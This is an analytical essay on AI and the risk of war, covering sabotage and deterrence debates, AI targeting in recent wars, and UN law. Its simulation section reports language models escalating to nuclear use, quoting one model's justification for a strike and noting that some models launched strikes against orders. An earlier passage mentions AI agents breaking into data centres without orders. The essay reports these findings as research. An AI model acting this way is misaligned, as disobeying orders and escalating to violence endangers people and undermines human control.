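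Some argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. On this view, each state will disable a dangerous project before it succeeds, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage states from starting one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such a standoff as a possible default, in which states could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains, though the threat alone might lead governments to avoid provocative projects.

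*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of three RAND critics of MAIM, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. The essay adds that the threat probably wouldn't slow AI development, especially if a country could reach superintelligence before its rival acted.

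The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is misleading. A government that retaliates for a nuclear strike is responding to an unmistakable event, while MAIM would require it to attack a nuclear power over a research result. A defender of MAIM can answer that sabotage only has to delay a project, and that the largest training runs depend on a few enormous data centres.

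Limited, deniable sabotage is more plausible than bombing. Mueller notes that attacks that need few resources can be tempting even when they will probably fail, and that threats of punishment work poorly if the victim can't identify the attacker. But such sabotage would probably delay a rival only briefly, and blaming the wrong party could start a crisis. After the incidents of 2026, a government that finds an intruder in its data centre has to consider whether a rival sent it or an AI agent broke in without orders.

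### Promising not to exploit a lead

A leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that such a promise would serve American interests by making preventive war less likely. They compare it to American policy during the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

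In the worked example, the declining state needs at least 0.3 in the second period to prefer peace, but the rising state could then get away with offering 0.1. It would therefore gain 0.2 by breaking a promise to give 0.3. The promise becomes credible if the rising state first gives a third party a deposit of more than 0.2, which it loses if it breaks the promise.

Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, but see two problems with promises of this kind. The gains from exploiting a decisive lead might be so large that no affordable deposit could match them. Leaders and their aims also change, so a rival that trusts today's president may not trust the next one.

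They think other signals would work less well. A public promise puts a country's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might be too weak to do so. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill would also prove little, because an aggressive state would pay for the same gesture. It has even more to gain than a restrained state from not being attacked before it takes over.

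A stronger approach would be to make exploitation impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers can write such a rule into the document that describes how a model should behave, but they can't yet make models follow rules reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that no secret model existed. Even a model that followed the rule might do research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the rule.

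A promise from Washington might also have to cover private companies. According to a study that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as evidence of American state power.

It is thus very hard to make a credible promise to a rival that is certain that the United States will gain a decisive lead and that it wants to use that lead. Real rivals are less certain, and they may expect any lead to be temporary. In the example with doubt, persuading the declining state to lower *b* from 0.65 to 0.55 is enough to prevent war, so even weak assurances could be worth making.

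Fearon suggested in 1995 that a rising state could also give away or limit some of its new strength. When one European power gained territory, the others often received "compensation" for the same reason. An AI equivalent would be letting a rival buy enough chips to keep up, but that would sacrifice much of the lead that current American policy tries to protect.

### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

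Peace in the third row of the table depends on war remaining very damaging to both sides. If AI let one nuclear power destroy the other's weapons or stop all its missiles, that power would have less to lose from war, and the other would have reason to fear an attack.

Fearon argued in the 2025 RAND collection that this is unlikely. Nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States. Huge economic growth from AI would not change this.

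To escape mutual vulnerability, a state would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden bombs almost at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Even with only 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. The defender could make the attack harder with decoys, unpredictable movements and command systems disconnected from outside networks.

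Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. States could also smuggle small bombs into a rival's cities. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, as Pruet and colleagues fear, Fearon repeats a suggestion that states could move them into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships.

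Some of these countermeasures are themselves dangerous, and they take time. A very fast advance in AI could make a deterrent vulnerable for a few years before its owner adapted. Fearon also admits he has no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers. Rendall and colleagues quote the suggestion that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies to such arguments that we cannot discuss policy if we may imagine any power that physics allows. His case is most convincing for systems not far beyond today's, because it relies on limits in hardware, testing and information more than on limits in intelligence.

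Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail over one with better conventional forces. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly argue that the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that Russians care about enough, because they can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. Fearon doesn't claim that nuclear weapons prevent all wars. Better AI could still help a state seize less vital territory, and AI-guided missiles could help China disable American forces early in a war over Taiwan.

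If this is right, nuclear weapons limit how far AI can determine relations between the countries that have them. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally don't have that protection. But Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, so a government might still attack to prevent a disarming strike that it wrongly believed AI had made possible.

### Speed, secrecy and safety

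Kreps takes the unusual position that faster progress towards AGI could make war less likely. On this view, the most dangerous period is before AGI, when nobody knows how close a rival is. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI could later help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

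Kreps assumes that governments and companies would reveal enough about their computing power and test results for others to follow their progress. This is a large assumption because a country in a race has good reason to hide its work, as Kreps partly concedes. Transparency would also solve only one of Fearon's two problems, since the states in the worked example fight even though both know exactly how strong each will be.

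Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. Companies sometimes used to hold back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they were describing outside safety tests that lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Brundage attributes the change partly to better testing methods and partly to competition. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the companies might relax their safeguards if others did. Brundage expects armed forces to face the same pressure, and thinks an international crisis is likely without common standards and a way to check compliance.

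Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning a race, and the winner's system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If one of them skips safety tests, its chance of winning rises to 80%, but its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the other skips them too, each again has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from 1% to 10%.

Racing can also weaken safety work in less direct ways. Rendall and colleagues argue that it leaves less time to learn how to control advanced AI, takes money and staff from that research, and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together. Secrecy keeps outsiders from debating the risks.

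In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued that the United States should race for a comfortable lead because it could then give up some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that American leaders would actually use the lead for safety. In their view, the Trump administration has so far shown little concern for safety.

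*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues more generally that a race to build superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and if states put their own survival first. If both are true, however, a rival has a strong reason to attack before it loses the race. A race would also increase the risks of losing control of AI and of damaging liberal democracy. Anyone who rejects these assumptions to avoid the conclusion about war also gives up much of the reason to race.

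### Whether the United States and China are racing

Several American developers openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive work, and they are competing with one another. Some American officials want the government to join the race. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Yet it has repeatedly loosened limits on chip exports, for example by conditionally allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H20. A government that put reaching superintelligence above everything else would probably not loosen those limits.

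The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is weaker. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China's public statements and behaviour did not clearly show an intention to get there first. They also did not find the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Technology companies did much of the lobbying.

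Public behaviour can't rule out a secret project. China also has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a Chinese government that wanted to race but couldn't might look much like one that had decided not to. The two countries also compete over AI in other ways. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, divides the competition into five races, only one of which is for AGI. China could be trying hard to lead in the use of AI in factories, for example, without racing to build superintelligence.

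An AI race could lead to war even if only one state is racing. In Fearon's model, the declining state only has to expect that its rival will soon be much stronger. If China came to believe that American companies were close to a decisive lead, it could start racing too or consider an attack, even if it had paid little attention to superintelligence before. American talk of a race makes that belief more likely.

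In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, whether or not there is a race and whatever course AI development takes. Some of these steps could look threatening to China, but a rival has less reason to sabotage a data centre that can survive the attempt.

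## AI in current wars and in crises

The argument about preventive war depends mostly on forecasts. But armed forces already use AI to select targets, steer drones and sort intelligence, so researchers can examine whether AI has changed the course of their wars or only the speed and cost of fighting.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Ukrainian forces use programs called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Ukraine and Russia have also both put AI into small attack drones. A pilot normally flies these drones over a radio link, which the enemy can jam. With AI, the pilot picks a target and the software tracks it by camera, so the drone can finish its attack after losing the link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated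 in 2025 that self-steering raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs a fifth as many drones for each hit.

Drones have made it dangerous to gather troops or vehicles near the front in this war, which helps explain why neither side advanced far between 2023 and 2025. But human pilots flew most of them, and a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable resists jamming without any AI. Russia has adopted the same methods. AI has made each hit cheaper and may have helped a smaller army hold its ground, but nobody has separated its effect from that of cheap drones in general.

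In Gaza, Israel used the program Gospel to recommend targets and another, Lavender, to search databases of suspected combatants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while AI produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that it was wrong about one in ten of them, and that officers sometimes spent 20 seconds on each case. The armed forces denied using AI to identify militants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. They also think Lavender's results reflected how much certainty commanders had chosen to require, which would mean that people set the error rate.

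AI clearly sped up Israel's bombing of Gaza, but there is little sign that it changed the result. Israel controlled the air and could have bombed Gaza heavily without AI, and two years of bombing had not removed Hamas by the ceasefire of October 2025.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages. Anthropic's model Claude ranked targets within it, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports that preparing a strike took a few hours instead of up to 72 hours, and that people still made the final decision. Before the war, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003.

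The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and had hit 13,000 targets within a month. Nine months later they had not won. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Khamenei's son led the country, Iranian forces were still attacking American troops and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of targets. American commanders had the same problem in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven existed.

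Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If Feldstein is right, AI affected the war by encouraging leaders to expect quick success. They would then resemble the overconfident army in RAND's commentary.

### From a crisis to a war

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis after their warships collide. Each can use AI to find and attack targets within minutes, so each feels it must decide quickly. A warning program reports that the other side is preparing to attack, and officers believe it. Automated defences on both sides then react to each other's movements, and a forged recording persuades one leader that the other has already ordered an attack. Some of these steps are much better supported by evidence than others.

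#### Less time to decide

Current wars show that AI shortens the time an attacker needs. In Iran, Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The claim that AI also shortens the time leaders have to choose between war and peace still rests largely on argument and on analogies such as the railway timetables of 1914, because nobody has yet documented a crisis in which this happened.

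Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide. If a government has 60 minutes of warning and its analysts need 40, leaders have 20 minutes left. If AI does the analysis in 5 minutes, they have 55. They lose the whole gain only if the enemy's attack becomes at least 35 minutes faster.

#### Too much trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The best wartime evidence comes from the first day of the Iran war, when an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what officials who know the findings told Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed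 it as a military site. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts had noticed, but nobody corrected the database. The officials also blamed hurried schedules and heavy reliance on AI.

People made the original mistake at Minab by failing to update a record, and AI let them act on that record faster and with less checking. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often caused civilian deaths before AI, and that AI can speed up the same errors when it copies existing procedures. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

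Experiments on soldiers are rare. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target in a hypothetical military task. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the same test, 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar in age and education to the cadets, were more prone to misplaced trust or distrust. Training may explain the difference, although the study cannot prove it. The cadets also answered a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, in conditions very unlike a crisis. Other research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people misplace their trust more often when a system is consistently accurate, so better AI could worsen the problem.

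Distrust of automated systems can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

#### Systems that react to each other

No known battle has begun because two armies' automated systems provoked each other. The closest real case is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales and share prices plunged within minutes. A five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall, but rival armies have no shared exchange that could pause a battle. In a RAND wargame published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the human players had not intended. One game is weak evidence,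 so the claim that automated systems could set off a battle in this way rests mainly on argument.

#### Forged evidence

People have already used AI to make fake videos in wartime. In March 2022, one showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, but it was crude, and he quickly denied it. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a manipulated video appeared to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft. It spread widely, but the two governments agreed to a ceasefire within days.

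Doctored evidence can help start a war even without AI. In 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck edited a telegram to make it insulting, and France declared war within a week. AI makes convincing forgeries easier to make, but governments have secret intelligence to check them against. The claim that a forgery could push a modern government into war therefore rests on reasoning rather than evidence. A more likely danger is that leaders stop believing genuine messages from the other side when believing them matters most.

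Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to fill part of this gap by having language models play leaders or their advisers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times, for 150 games. It scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

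All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict, and none de-escalated significantly later. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in that scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21% of actions by the four models with safety training, but about 7% of actions by a version of GPT-4 without it. That version's output once gave this justification for a nuclear attack: "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the results depend on how researchers word the instructions.

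Their study included no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise the American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated such teams, playing 80 games in each version of the experiment. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, and two more often let an AI weapon select targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to imitate people.

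These models are now obsolete, but newer ones have shown similar tendencies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models. In that study, some models launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), a strategist at King's College London, ran the most detailed of these games for *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Simulated accidents occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player who had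 made the choice was told.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model ever used any of the eight kinds of concession available.

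In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models. In games with one, it escalated sharply as defeat approached and won 75% of its matches. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, peaceful behaviour in a test under one set of conditions is weak evidence of how a model will act under others.

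#### Two studies from August 2026

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on 151 expert-written scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

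The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the choices had changed.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. Even when the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English but in none in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs, regardless of language. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, so the study does not account for these refusals, a safeguard that might matter in practice.

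The games differ too much for a simple comparison of their results.

| Study | Decisions in each run | Opponent's response | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 14 turns | Other models respond | Up to 0.21% of actions with safety training, about 7% without |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 2 moves | Scripted | Not among the options |
| Payne | About 16 turns | Another model responds | 95% of games |
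| Jensen and colleagues | 1 | None | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | 1 | Cannot retaliate | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |

Much of the gap between Payne's 95% and the benchmark's 2% arises because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. The two players in Payne's games together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one attack in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The rest presumably comes from differences in the models and the study design, since Payne's players had to respond to an opponent who was also escalating.

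#### What the games show about real leaders

Crisis simulations with AI models show little about how leaders would act. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly promised to remove its own from Turkey. The models Payne tested never made any concession. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev.

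The design of the games may explain some of this. Payne told some players that their opportunity might not come again, and described one of the leaders as unpredictable. A model that follows such instructions is playing a part. But human players don't face real consequences either, and Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious.

The studies are better evidence about the advice leaders might receive. A staff officer could ask a model the same question twice, get a nuclear threat the first time and a diplomatic proposal the second, and pass on whichever seemed more convincing. None of the experiments tested whether officials would follow such advice, and that question matters most for the risk of war.

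### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch with Perimeter, a system it put into service in 1985 that is often known in the West as the Dead Hand. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but left the final step to people.

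Perimeter had a stabilising purpose. Leaders who knew that their country could retaliate even after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflected from clouds. A rule requiring a human decision would have been useless if Petrov had trusted the computer.

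CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) argues that the danger of using AI near nuclear weapons depends on the role people keep, whether one failed AI system could bring down the rest, and whether AI favours attack or defence. Existing pledges mostly concern the role of people. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The White House put it in a written statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

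President Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, at least by the American account. After the two met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua used more general words, writing that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

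VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. Nor have they defined a "major" operation or said how much a person must do to count as involved. The 2024 pledge is narrower but better documented.

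The Iran campaign would have satisfied Bessent's wording, because a president ordered the war and officers approved the strikes, including the one on Minab. A useful rule would also have to specify how long a person has to check a recommendation, what information they see, and whether they can realistically refuse it. Pledges about nuclear launch have a similar gap, because they cover the decision but leave governments free to use AI for the warnings and options that shape it.

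### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

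Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, though nobody has established how many of the breaches involved AI. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

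None of these attacks is known to have brought two states close to war. The danger is greater if a power grid or a military network fails during a crisis, because a government may have only hours to work out who was responsible. The attacks are already part of the rivalry between the United States and China. Bessent cited cyberattacks carried out with "dangerous" Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker who uses a Chinese one may not be Chinese.

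### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

A smaller war could also grow into a great-power war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) describes the danger as a product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the situation fail.

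AI could increase the risk of great-power war by making attempts to calm crises fail more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 60 smaller wars, great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, and 20% of those create serious pressure to escalate. If attempts to calm the situation fail 1% of the time, the expected number of great-power wars is 60 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.012. If AI raised the failure rate to 5%, the expected number would be 0.06, five times as high, even if AI caused no new wars and drew no one else into existing ones.

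Sixty-one conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could activate America's defence treaty with the Philippines. They also point to India and Pakistan, and to Sudan, where at least six outside states support the warring sides.

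The Cold War is the main evidence against the argument Kempkey and colleagues make. The superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars, none of which became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders barely managed the danger. American warning systems, for example, produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Countries backing opposite sides also did not always avoid fighting each other, since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea.

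To contain those crises, leaders relied on private channels, hours to decide, and allies they could restrain or disown. AI could weaken all three by speeding up combat, spreading disinformation and tying great powers more closely to the forces they support. But states also use proxies to avoid fighting each other directly, and cheap autonomous weapons may make that easier. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that AI is "somewhat likely" to make the route from smaller wars to a great-power war more dangerous, but accept that the increase may be small. They map the causal steps well but cite no case yet of AI turning a smaller war into a larger one.

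### How AI could steady a crisis

Better warning systems could prevent some mistaken wars. Suppose a system detects 99.9% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is real only about 1% of the time. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000, an alarm is real about half the time. If AI reduced false alarms to one day in 10,000, these figures would rise to about 9% on an ordinary day and 91% in a crisis.

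Leaders would then face far fewer false alarms. But an officer in Petrov's position would find each remaining false alarm much harder to dismiss, and in this example one crisis alarm in eleven would still be false. Engineers also can't easily measure such error rates, because no country has ever suffered the kind of attack these systems are meant to detect.

AI can also help inspectors monitor agreements. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri used it to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. The software and a quick human check took 42 minutes, while human experts needed about 60 hours to search the same images with similar accuracy. Inspectors could use this method to count silos or spot a forbidden base early. Military planners could also use it to target the same sites, so it is safest to use on weapons that could survive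 an attack even after being located.

An agreement on military AI itself would be harder to monitor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

States can also use AI in other stabilising ways without an agreement with a rival. CNAS recommends using it to protect satellites and computer networks, which would give an enemy less reason to attack them early in a crisis. Armed forces could also use AI to compare their target lists with recent satellite images and flag changes, such as a new wall or playground, before a strike. Lewis says armed forces rarely ask developers for tools that protect civilians and therefore do not get them.

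## What the United Nations means by a threat to peace and security

Diplomats who warn about these dangers often call AI a threat to international peace and security. In everyday speech, the phrase means that AI makes war more likely. A similar phrase in UN law describes a formal finding that only the Security Council can make and that can oblige every member state to act.

### Discussing a subject and finding a threat

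The Security Council has fifteen members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent members and can each veto a resolution. The General Assembly, in which all member states vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

Article 24 of the UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security. This responsibility is broad enough for the Council to discuss almost any subject, and it has held its main debates on AI under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security". Discussing AI under this heading doesn't mean the Council considers it a threat. The Indian Express reports that Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that it faced "an unprecedented threat", but a guest speaker's words have no legal effect.

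If the Security Council determines under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", it can impose binding measures under Article 41, such as sanctions or the interruption of communications, or authorise military force under Article 42. The determination requires nine votes and no veto. The Council also has a weaker power under Article 34 to investigate any situation that might cause friction between states.

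The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, describes the Security Council's findings that such a threat exists as more political than legal. It also calls the Charter technology-neutral, because the Charter's rules concern effects rather than the means that produce them. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. Malicious code that shuts down a power station can therefore concern the Council as much as a missile that hits one.

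### Weapons, Ebola and climate change

The Council's founders mainly had wars between states in mind, but its members have since applied Article 39 much more widely. In April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. It required every state to outlaw the acquisition of such weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control the materials needed to make them. The Council was responding to a general, open-ended danger. Some governments objected that fifteen states were making law for all the others.

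In Resolution 2177, adopted unanimously in September 2014, the Security Council extended the idea to disease, finding that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The outbreak involved no armed attack, but it endangered the recovery of Liberia and Sierra Leone from civil war. The Council imposed no sanctions and mainly asked states to send help and lift travel restrictions. In 2020 it used weaker wording for COVID-19, calling the pandemic only "likely to endanger" international peace and security.

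Some members objected to extending the Council's role to climate change. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. Twelve members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against it, and Russia vetoed it, even though the draft did not seek a finding under Article 39. Russia argued that the resolution would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India argued that the subject belonged in the UN climate talks, in which all states take part.

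These precedents suggest that a resolution's demands on the permanent members matter at least as much as the seriousness of the danger. Resolution 1540 did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals, and the Ebola resolution required little of them.

### Five meetings on AI

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said AI would fundamentally alter every aspect of human life. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports. Brazil cautioned that concentrating the discussion in the Council would treat AI too much as a security matter.

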